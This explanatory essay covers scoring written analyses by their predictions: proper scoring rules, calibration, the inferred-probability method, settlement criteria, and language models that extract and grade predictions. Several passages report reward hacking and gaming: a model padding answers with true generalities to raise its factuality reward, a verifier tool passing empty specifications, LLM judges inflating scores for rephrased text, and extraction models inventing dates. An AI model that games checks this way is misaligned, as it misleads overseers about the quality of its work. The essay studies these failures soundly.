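# Turning written analyses into testable predictions to measure how informative they are

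## What does it mean to judge an analysis by its predictions?

An analysis is a prose document that argues for conclusions, such as a strategy memo, an intelligence report, a policy paper or a research claim. There is no answer key for a memo on whether a government should subsidise battery factories, but one way to judge it is to find its testable predictions and wait for the outcomes. A testable prediction is a statement about later observations, with a date and criteria precise enough for an outsider to judge it true or false. The first methods for scoring such predictions came from meteorology. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces them to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a scoring formula that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Researchers have since applied such formulas to political experts, and the forecasting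 websites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open use them to score their users.

The more usual way to grade an analysis is to have someone read it. After the failures over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq's supposed weapons, US intelligence officials wrote standards for good analysis, with a detailed rubric for marking reports. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had fifteen people with graduate training in the humanities apply that rubric to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, after two hours of joint practice. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.40 is poor, a single rater's mark scored 0.366, the average of three raters 0.608, and the average of all fifteen 0.897. A panel can produce a stable mark, though this takes more people's time. The experiment left open whether reports with high marks also make accurate predictions.

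Language models cost less than human readers but are easier to fool. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic ways of scoring peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions against a reference text. Language-model judges agreed best with human ratings. But when the researchers rewrote the texts without adding information, by rephrasing them, appending filler or making the claims sound stronger, the judges' scores rose significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model. Some judges gave higher scores to shallow versions that a model had written from little more than a headline and an opening paragraph. The four judge models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. On the other hand, these judges had a reference text to compare with, and a strategy memo usually has none.

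### Correct and informative

Checking predictions against events makes the grade depend much less on the grader's taste. It also creates a problem, because a text can be correct without being informative. Its statements may turn out to be true but tell readers nothing they did not already know.

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes a tension between accuracy and informativeness, in which a coarse estimate is more likely to be accurate but less useful to the person who asked. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) gives the example of a forecaster who could put next year's inflation at 5%, at 4–6% or at 2–20%. The widest range is the most likely to be correct, but few people would find it helpful. In one of Yaniv and Foster's experiments, people saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in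 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. Ninety per cent thought the first estimate was better, although only the second was correct. Yaniv and Foster also note that listeners can tell at once whether a forecast is informative but learn only later whether it was accurate, which gives forecasters who talk to people a reason to be specific.

An automated fact check creates the opposite incentive, because it penalizes false statements but not empty ones. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answers "No comment" to every question is rated perfectly truthful. Software verification has the same problem, though its check is stricter. A tool writes a formal specification, which is a machine-readable description of what a program does,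 and a verifier proves that the program conforms to it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports that 25.7% of the specifications that passed the verifier had no content. One tool's output passed for 255 programs, and in every case the tool had returned the program without any annotations.

The loophole matters more once a check becomes a training reward, since training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small language model to write long factual answers. Their software split each answer into single claims, searched the web for support, and computed precision, the share of claims with support. One correct fact gives the same perfect precision as fifty, so a model can raise its score by writing less. When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, it rose from 45.0% to 69.7%. The answers also became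 more detailed, with supported claims rising from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, but they drifted away from the question, and a language-model judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of correct claims raised precision and detail further, but the judge's preference fell to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with true generalities. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

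Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with precision at 68.1%. But that reward depends on a language-model judge, which has the weaknesses that Xu and colleagues found in such judges. Counting facts is no substitute for judging relevance. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to meet a level of factuality set by the user, using example answers from which they had deleted the least certain facts first. They measured informativeness as the number of facts in the answer, and the reply about Leon Wildes would score very well on that measure.

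People who know they are being scored may react as the models did. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, describes a browser tool that rates public figures on the record of their past statements, and lists "incentivizing boringness" among the tool's problems. It is hard to design incentives that keep authors from committing only to safe claims.

### A memo on battery factories

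Suppose that an adviser in an economics ministry writes a memo in favour of keeping a subsidy for battery factories. The memo is fictional. It contains these three sentences:

- (a) "Demand for grid batteries will keep growing."
- (b) "The subsidy is likely to bring substantial new capacity."
- (c) "If it is withdrawn, producers will move abroad."

Sentence (a) is a safe prediction. An informed person who had never seen the memo might already put the chance of growing demand at 97%. The baseline forecast is the probability that an informed person, a crowd, a market or a model would give without the analysis, and a prediction is safe if its baseline forecast is already close to 100%. Demand will probably grow, as the memo predicts, but the minister will have learned almost nothing from it.

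Sentence (b) is vague. "Likely" could mean 55% or 90%, "substantial" has no threshold, and there is no date. If one modest factory opens in four years, the adviser and the subsidy's opponents can both claim they were right. Such vagueness is common even among professionals who try to be specific. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected forecasts from about six years of reports by an intelligence unit whose analysts attached numerical probabilities to most of their judgments. About 20% of the forecasts with a number had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough. Roughly 16% of all forecasts had no number, only words such as "could" or "might".

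Sentence (c) is conditional. If the ministry keeps the subsidy, nobody will observe what producers would have done without it, so nobody can check whether the sentence was right. If the ministry withdraws the subsidy and producers leave, they may have left for other reasons, such as cheaper electricity elsewhere.

### How to score a probability

Suppose now that someone has reworded sentence (b) so that an outsider can judge it, and has given it a probability of 80%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

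Brier score = (p − o)²

The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the capacity arrives and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, its unit is the bit. The 80% forecast scores log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 if the capacity arrives and log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 if it does not. Higher is better here, though some publications reverse the sign of one score or the other. The two scores differ most in how they treat overconfidence. A 99% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible 1, while its log score is −6.64 and would fall without limit as the forecast approached 100%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome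 and is out of the game.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the rule would not be proper. Reporting 70% would then have an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% only 0.30, so the forecaster would expect a better score by exaggerating.

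Proper rules can still rank forecasters differently. In MacKay's example, the favourite wins a football match after one person gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The first person gets the better Brier score, because that score also depends on how a forecaster spreads probability over the results that did not occur. The second gets the better log score, having given more probability to the actual result. The choice of rule also has some effect when the score is a training reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper rules by training one language model separately under each on 7,076 questions about news events with known outcomes, then testing it on 965 others. Training with the Brier score lowered the model's average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165, the best of the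 five. Training with the log score gave the best log score and the closest match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The differences between these two versions were small.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven of every ten events given a 70% chance should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. To illustrate the difference, three hypothetical forecasters each judge the same ten events, five of which happen.

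| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 40% for five, 30% for five | all of the first five, none of the others | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

Anna has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Carla sorted the events perfectly and attached badly wrong numbers to them. The last three columns fit together through a formula that Mandel and Barnes and MacKay both set out:

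Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all events that happened, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends on the events, not the forecaster. Discrimination is the average squared difference between f and the share of events that happened in each group of forecasts. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the share of events that happened in its group.

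Statisticians usually call discrimination "resolution", but forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its outcome is known. Mandel and Barnes use the word both ways in one paper, for discrimination and in the phrase "resolution time frame". To avoid confusion, it is better to call the statistical property "discrimination" and to use "settling" for deciding whether the predicted event happened.

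An analysis can have excellent calibration and discrimination without being informative. A memo would do so by giving 99% to things everyone expects and 1% to things nobody expects. Raw scores also depend on how hard the events were to predict. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who ignores the day's conditions and always says "10%" gets an average Brier score of 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says "50%" gets 0.25. MacKay describes this kind of lazy forecaster as the one to beat.

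Scoring a text therefore takes five steps. First, a person or a language model extracts the predictions and rewords them so that an outsider can settle them, adding settlement criteria, which are the written rule, source and deadline for the decision. Second, each prediction needs a probability. If the author gave none, readers supply an inferred probability, which is the one they think the text implies, regardless of their own beliefs. The third step is to wait for the deadline, which may be weeks or decades away. Fourth, someone settles the prediction by the criteria, ideally without knowing what the analysis had forecast. The fifth step is to score the forecast and compare the result with the score of a baseline forecast from when the analysis appeared. With log scores, the difference is the information gain, in bits. If demand grew as everybody expected, the information gain for sentence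 (a) of the memo would be close to zero.

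## How is a sentence of prose turned into a forecast that can be settled?

In January 2006 the private intelligence company Stratfor wrote that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts, and that the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". Nobody can score either sentence as it stands. A fair chance might be 20% or 80%, and after a negotiated settlement each side could say that the other had backed down. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) gives both examples and proposes scoring such sentences by keeping the vague wording and having people interpret it. Forecasting websites instead replace vague wording with a precise question, which makes the outcome clearer but may change what the author meant.

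### The inferred probability method

Researchers first list the future events that a document mentions. The team's protocol, *Rules for Composing Event Statements* (2011), requires them to keep the author's words even where these are unclear, add a time span, and remove any word of probability. For example, a 2006 US intelligence report described new jihadist networks as "increasingly likely to emerge". In the list, this becomes the statement that there will be such networks between April 2006 and April 2007. Researchers can drop "likely" because the people who later supply the probabilities will read the whole document.

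Conditional sentences are harder to turn into forecasts. The same report argued that greater pluralism in Muslim-majority nations would ease some of the grievances that jihadists exploit. The protocol splits this into separate events, including "there will be greater pluralism", which the report had not predicted. Researchers therefore label hypothetical events and policy recommendations, and exclude whatever depends on them from the accuracy analysis. This rule would exclude sentence (c) of the battery memo, about producers moving abroad if the subsidy ends, which needs a different method.

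Next, several readers receive the document and the list. For each event, they either write down the probability they infer or skip the event. The researchers average the answers.

A separate group of raters then judges whether each event happened. They see only the event statements, now in the past tense, and do not know whether the document called an event likely or unlikely. Each rater works alone and answers on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle. Once an event has an outcome, the researchers can score its averaged probability like any other forecast.

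The table shows four events from a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The error is the distance between the average probability and the outcome.

| Event between January 2007 and mid-2009 | Readers' inferred probabilities | Raters' verdicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk will violently resist what they see as Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | yes, don't know | 0.12 |
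| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq | 80%, 85%, no answer | no, don't know | 0.83 |
| Syria will provide a safe haven for expatriate Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | yes, no | none |

The large error in the second row rests on one rater's "no", which the team accepted because the other rater did not contradict it. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), an earlier paper on the project, reports that five readers gave this event a probability between 70% and 85%. It also quotes an example of the raters' complaints, "What the heck does 'major driver' really mean?", so readers can evidently agree on the probability of an event even when it has not been defined.

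The fourth row has a different fault. The Estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate the safe haven, and the extraction kept the author's vocabulary but turned that intention into a forecast of success. Readers' answers ranged from 30% to 70%. Lehner and colleagues treat such wide disagreement as evidence that a forecast was largely meaningless.

### Fourteen documents and 237 events

The 2012 study used nine Stratfor forecasts, three documents from the defence publisher Jane's and the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. Together they contained 237 events. The readers were staff of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, and most had worked in intelligence or policy.

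Three people read all fourteen documents. On the 201 events that all three gave a probability, their agreement was 0.70, where 1 means identical answers. Six people read the two Estimates, and their agreement was 0.62. Some readers saw more confidence in the same texts than others did. Readers' average probabilities ranged from 62% to 71%, so a document's score depends partly on who reads it.

When two raters both reached a verdict on an event, they agreed 79% of the time. Majority rule classified 115 events as having happened and 72 as not having happened. The other 50, about a fifth of the total, had no usable outcome.

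The inferred probabilities had good calibration but poor accuracy. The gap between the inferred probability and the share of events that happened averaged 11 percentage points. But the mean absolute error was 0.356, which is poor when always answering 50% gives 0.50. Even the events that did not happen had an average inferred probability of 52%, compared with 74% for those that did.

Lehner and colleagues explain the contradiction by two habits of people who write such documents. They leave out the obvious, since space is short and officials want help with the difficult questions. They also describe what will probably happen more often than what probably won't. As a result, 61% of the inferred probabilities lay between 70% and 90%. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated forecaster publishes only forecasts of 75%. The expected error is then

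0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

and discrimination is zero, because every event has the same forecast. The documents' error of 0.356 is therefore close to what a perfectly calibrated author with these habits would get. The team concluded that error and discrimination say little about documents whose authors chose their own events, while calibration remains informative. If several documents are compared on one common set of questions, all three measures become usable again.

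Absolute error is also flawed because it is not a proper scoring rule. The team acknowledge this, but chose it because it is easy to understand. The Brier score would not have solved the selection problem. It would give the same perfectly calibrated forecaster 0.19, not much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

These writers left out the obvious rather than padding their reports with safe predictions, which helps anyone who wants to grade the analyses. But they presumably did not expect anyone to score their reports, and might have added safe predictions if they had.

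Putting numbers on vague prose after the fact gave calibration in the normal range for forecasters who give numbers themselves. The miscalibration term of the Brier score was 0.018 for the documents. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found 0.025 for political experts who answered precise questions with numbers, and the figure was 0.014 in a study of intelligence analysts who attached numbers to their forecasts.

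Readers may have benefited from hindsight, because they read eleven of the documents years after the events. To check, the team had readers infer probabilities from three Stratfor forecasts early in 2011, the year the forecasts covered. Their average error was 0.31, against 0.38 for Stratfor's older forecasts, and calibration was about the same, so the readers of old documents had no visible advantage. This comparison is weak, however, because one of the 2011 documents, on Sudan, contained fourteen events to which readers gave an average probability of 7.5%, and none of them happened. Easy cases like these lower the average error even without hindsight.

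### Correcting for mistaken raters

If two raters disagree on a fifth of the events, some of their verdicts must be wrong. Their rate of agreement gives an estimate of how many. Suppose that each rater is right with probability *a*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79

which gives *a* ≈ 0.88.

Mistakes pull the observed share of events that happened towards 50%. If 75% of a set of events really happened and raters are right 90% of the time, they will report 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The calculation also works in reverse:

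true share = (observed share + a − 1) / (2a − 1) = (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.75

Lehner and colleagues used a finer version of the correction that treats events with one verdict separately from events with two. A single rater is right 88% of the time, while two who agree are right about 98% of the time if the event had a prior probability of 50%. Raters had marked 41 of the 51 events with an inferred probability of about 90% as true, or 80%, and the correction raised this to 84%. It barely changed the accuracy figures across all the events.

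The correction assumes that raters are equally good, that they err equally often in both directions, and that they err independently. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Two raters who rely on the same mistaken news report will agree with each other, and the formula will then overestimate their accuracy. No formula can help with "major driver", because there is no true verdict to recover if the phrase has no definite meaning.

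### How likely is "likely"?

Intelligence officers discovered early that people read verbal probabilities differently. In March 1951 a US estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped to write it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent's answer of about 65% startled the official, whose staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

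Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that tied a few phrases to ranges of odds. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, with "likely" as a synonym. They reserved "possible" and "could", with no odds attached, for matters on which the evidence did not allow an estimate. Kent never got the agencies to adopt the scale as a standard glossary. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that intelligence staff broadly agreed on "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

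A much larger survey had similar results. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski, 2026) describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned numbers to 19 phrases. The figures below come from Thimons's (2026) analysis of the data, in *Tidy Tuesday*.

| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
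| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

The median for "likely" is exactly Kent's number, and the range is close to his. "Realistic possibility" is the worst phrase on the list. Kucharski notes that British intelligence officially defines it as a 40–50% chance, which excludes even the median answer. The participants were volunteers, mostly British or American and highly educated, and other readers may differ more. An older study cited by Lehner and colleagues found interpretations of "likely" ranging from 30% to 80%.

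Language models could do this reading more cheaply. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven phrases and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases as people do but gave somewhat higher numbers, with the largest gap at "possible" (51% for models, 37% for people). However, a researcher writing in Fortune (2026) reports that models often fail to match people on such words. Interpreting a single phrase is also easier than interpreting a whole document. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when they believed the statement it was attached to. People do this too, but much less. This is a problem because an inferred probability is supposed to leave out the reader's own beliefs.

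### What coarse wording costs

Even if everyone understood "likely" in the same way, the word would hide the difference between 60% and 85%. That matters if forecasters can tell the two apart. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, then told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the episode and measure how much accuracy forecasts lose through such wording.

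Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. They rounded the forecasts to the precision of common official wording and compared the Brier scores before and after. On a three-level scale, for example, "high confidence" covers the top third, so every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83%. The table shows the median worsening of the Brier score.

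| Official wording | Number of categories | All forecasters | Top 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We assess", "we believe" | 2 | 22% | 142% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 7% | 55% |
| The US intelligence agencies' scale of probability phrases | 7 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Coarse wording reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters most, because their numbers held more information to lose. But the losses are measured in proportion to the original scores, and the top group's scores were so good that a small absolute change looks large. With seven well-defined phrases, the typical loss was slight for everyone.

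The calculation also assumes that readers interpret each phrase as the official scale defines it. The survey shows that they do not, and their misreadings would add to the losses in the table. On the other hand, the forecasters were volunteers who made predictions an average of 76 days ahead. Fine distinctions between probabilities may be worth less over several years.

### Writing settlement criteria for the memo

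Sentence (b) of the battery memo, "The subsidy is likely to bring substantial new capacity", still needs a threshold, a deadline and a source. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, which sells automated forecasts, shows how one verb can make a question ambiguous. In "Will Waymo expand to London?", "expand" could mean that the driverless-car company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries its first paying passenger, and these events may be months apart.

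One possible version of sentence (b) is:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will battery factories in the country add at least 10 gigawatt-hours of annual production capacity?

The settlement criteria then deal with the cases that could cause a dispute:

- New capacity counts from a plant's first commercial delivery. Extensions of existing plants count, and announcements and unfinished buildings do not.
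- Closures elsewhere in the country do not reduce the total.
- The source is the statistics office's table of industrial capacity for 2029. If the office has not published it by 30 September 2030, the energy regulator's annual report replaces it.
- If neither source gives a figure, nobody scores the question.

The question now asks only whether the capacity arrives. It no longer mentions the subsidy, because counting factories can't show whether the subsidy caused the increase. The heading must reflect this. Metaculus tells question writers to match the wording to the conditions and to put details in the fine print. Its *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria, and "Will the battery subsidy work?" would fail that test because it asks about the subsidy's effect.

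FutureSearch also suggests reading forecasters' reasoning as an easy check on a finished question. If the forecasters focus on what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are too loose.

### Three thresholds and three readings

The memo does not give the figure of 10 gigawatt-hours, and other readers might take "substantial" to mean 5 or 20. Suppose "likely" means 75%, the median in the survey. Someone who reads "substantial" as at least 5 gigawatt-hours would then infer a 75% probability of reaching that amount, and a lower probability of reaching 10 or 20. Someone who reads it as at least 20 would infer that reaching 5 is nearly certain. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow that logic. The weights are the shares of readers who hold each reading.

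| What "substantial" means | Weight | Implied chance of at least 5 GWh | Of at least 10 GWh | Of at least 20 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 GWh | 0.3 | 75% | 45% | 15% |
| At least 10 GWh | 0.5 | 90% | 75% | 40% |
| At least 20 GWh | 0.2 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted average | | 86.5% | 69% | 39.5% |

For the threshold of 10 gigawatt-hours, the average is 0.3 × 45 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 69%. The same sentence implies about 87%, 69% or 40%, depending on the question's threshold.

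If factories add 12 gigawatt-hours, the memo's Brier score is 0.02 at the lowest threshold, 0.10 at the middle one and 0.16 at the highest. Anyone who chose the threshold after seeing the outcome could make the adviser look better or worse. The question writer should therefore fix the threshold in advance or score all three.

Forethought also proposes a weighted average over plausible interpretations, as its best guess for how its browser tool could handle vague claims. There are two ways to do this, and they give different results. One is to average the probabilities, as in the table, and score the average on a single question. With 12 gigawatt-hours and the middle threshold, the score is (0.69 − 1)² = 0.096. The other is to keep the 75%, settle the sentence separately under each reading, and average the scores. The sentence is true under the first two readings and false under the third:

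0.8 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.75 − 0)² = 0.1625

Averaging probabilities is more useful for measuring information gain, because the baseline forecast has to answer the same question as the memo. Settling each interpretation of the sentence separately is more faithful to the sentence, but leaves no single event for a crowd or market to bet on.

Neither method removes the advantage of being vague. An adviser who had written "a 75% chance of at least 10 gigawatt-hours" would score 0.06 if 12 arrived, better than the vague sentence under either method. If only 8 arrived, the precise adviser would score 0.56, while the vague one would score 0.48 with averaged probabilities and 0.41 with separate settling. A vague author scores worse than a precise one when things turn out as predicted and better when they don't, so an author who is worried about being wrong may still prefer to be vague.

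Averaging favors a vague text in another way, because the squared error of an averaged probability is never larger than the average of the separate squared errors. If 12 gigawatt-hours arrive, the three readings in the middle column score 0.30, 0.06 and 0.01, a weighted average of 0.124, but the averaged probability scores 0.096. The inferred probability method gives vague documents the same small advantage whenever it averages readers who disagree.

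### Does precision change the meaning?

Many authors dislike having their sentences made precise. Some who spoke to Lehner and colleagues argued that a phrase such as "backing down" conveys something important that a list of treaty terms would not, that a government will accept less than it said it wanted. They also objected that numbers imply more precision than the evidence can support. The US National Intelligence Council once defended its verbal phrases on the grounds that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend" (quoted by Friedman and colleagues). Kent called colleagues of this kind "poets", but agreed with them that many readers are poets too and will miss the distinctions a careful writer draws.

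Precise questions sometimes fail to measure what their writers cared about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question settled as "no". *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a market on whether the US government would forgive student debt. The rules counted only a law or an executive order, but the government forgave debt by other means, and many traders who had correctly predicted the relief lost money.

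These cases show that a good forecast can be misjudged because of a bad proxy, but vague wording can make a forecast hard to settle. Rethink Priorities also reports a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near its deadline in 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to decide.

Friedman and colleagues found that rounding numerical forecasts made them less accurate, which is evidence against the complaint that the numbers are false precision. Their results also partly supports the complaint, because the loss from using a good scale of seven phrases was less than 1% for a typical forecaster. The case against "we believe" and "a fair chance" is much stronger than the case against a well-defined "likely".

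A second reply is that people misremember their own forecasts. In Tetlock's research, which Lehner and colleagues cite, political analysts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than they had been, even though they had given numbers. Lehner and colleagues suspect that someone who wrote "may occur" will sincerely remember having meant "probably" if the event happened and "probably not" if it didn't. An author who doesn't commit to a meaning beforehand cannot learn much from the outcome.

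The inferred probability method leaves the phrase "backing down" as written, but raters then disagree. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, another LessWrong discussion, contrasts writing every detail into the rules beforehand with stating general principles and a procedure for deciding the details when they arise. As a compromise, an author could take the second approach, writing that "backing down" means accepting terms that the government had publicly rejected and naming a judge to apply this definition. That keeps more of the meaning than a list of treaty terms would, but it relies on human judgment again, so it is safer to have two judges decide separately and to publish how often they agree.

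## Can language models extract and settle predictions reliably?

Lehner and colleagues needed several people to read each document and others to judge the outcomes, and still had no usable verdict on a fifth of the events. Language models can do both jobs in minutes. In the most careful test so far, they correctly settled about 95% of well-written questions about recent news. They have been tested less on extraction and make more errors there, because when they reword a vague sentence, they often add a date, a threshold or a degree of certainty that the author did not give.

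### From a memo to a verdict

A complete pipeline has seven steps. For the battery memo, they would go like this:

1. A model reads the memo and copies out every sentence about the future.
2. It rewords each sentence so that an outsider can settle it. "Substantial new capacity" might become at least 10 gigawatt-hours.
3. It assigns a deadline, such as 31 December 2029, if the author gave none.
4. It removes duplicates. If the memo's summary repeats sentence (b), the adviser should get credit or blame for it only once.
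5. After the deadline, an agent (a model that can search the web and open pages by itself) looks for evidence.
6. The agent compares the evidence with the settlement criteria and gives a verdict.
7. It flags whatever it cannot settle, such as sentence (c), about producers who would leave if the ministry withdrew the subsidy.

Most of the author's meaning can get lost in steps 2 and 3, before anyone has looked at the evidence.

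### Dates and hedges that the model supplies

Jonny Spicer, who works at Sage, posted his prompt for extracting predictions about AI online. The language model must state each prediction clearly and give the year in which someone can evaluate it. If the author wrote "in 10 years", the model adds ten to the publication year. If the author gave no period, the model must use its "best judgment to assign a reasonable resolution year". The output doesn't show which years came from the author and which from the model.

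Hedges disappear too. The prompt lists an answer with an extra confidence field as invalid, so "might" and "almost certainly" can end up as the same flat statement. Spicer's second prompt tells the model to look for implicit, conditional and negative predictions it missed and to check that the confidence level matches the text, but the output format still has no field for confidence. It would be easy to add fields for the exact quotation, the author's hedge and the origin of the date.

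In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Spicer tried the method on a scenario for 2022 to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Spicer found 33 predictions by hand. The model o3-mini produced 29, of which Spicer judged 23 valid, including two that Spicer had overlooked. The model also merged separate claims into one and missed some passages entirely. From a passage set in 2024 about China's plans for Taiwan, it produced a prediction for 2030, although the passage doesn't mention that year. When Spicer asked it to settle the predictions, it gave a verdict on one for 2030, five years before that date.

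Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes an earlier test on a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov, from which the research firm Arb had already extracted and scored 14 predictions by hand. A model found 10 of the 14 and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. The number of predictions extracted varied from run to run, between 6 and 17 with GPT-4o and between 12 and 17 with the stronger o1, so a single run may produce an unrepresentative set. Spicer had also adjusted the prompt to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new text might be lower.

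These are small tests of old models. Studies from 2026 compare newer models with human coders more systematically, though on other tasks. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people and a model sorted software-engineering papers into 22 kinds of problem. The two people agreed on 65.9% of the papers, and the model agreed with them on 67.0% to 81.8%. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) covers a task closer to extraction, finding the clauses in two accounts that agree, conflict or appear in only one of them. An automatic pipeline found 98.8% of the clauses on a human list, and 98.4% of the clauses it found matched that list. Some of the mismatches were clauses the people had missed.

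Models do worse when they have to infer something. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), a model identified the information sources, topics and methods behind passages of stock analysts' reports. Two students checked the model's answers for 198 passages and found 73% of the answers accurate. Extracting predictions from a strategy memo is probably more like this task than like matching clauses, since many of the memo's predictions are implicit.

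### Grading a podcast

In late 2025 a software developer built a system that grades every prediction on the All-In podcast, in which four investors discuss technology and politics. The system transcribes the episodes, identifies the speakers, extracts their predictions and searches the web for outcomes. It then grades each prediction "right", "wrong", "ambiguous" or, if it is too early to tell, "inconclusive".

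The system publishes each speaker's exact words next to its summary, so anyone can compare them. In October 2025, one host said that the prediction market Polymarket showed a 90% chance that all Israeli hostages would return by the end of the month. The summary left out the 90%, and the system marked the prediction correct, although the host had only repeated a market price.

In another case, the remark "No one's gonna go back to the movie theaters" was summarized as a forecast that moviegoing would not recover to its pre-2020 level. The system marked this wrong even though, according to its own explanation, the industry remains below 2019 levels. The verdict fits the host's exaggeration better than it fits the summary. A third prediction had two parts: that Donald Trump was still a viable candidate for the 2024 Republican nomination, and that he would have to debate Ron DeSantis. The debate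 never took place, but the system scored the whole prediction as right.

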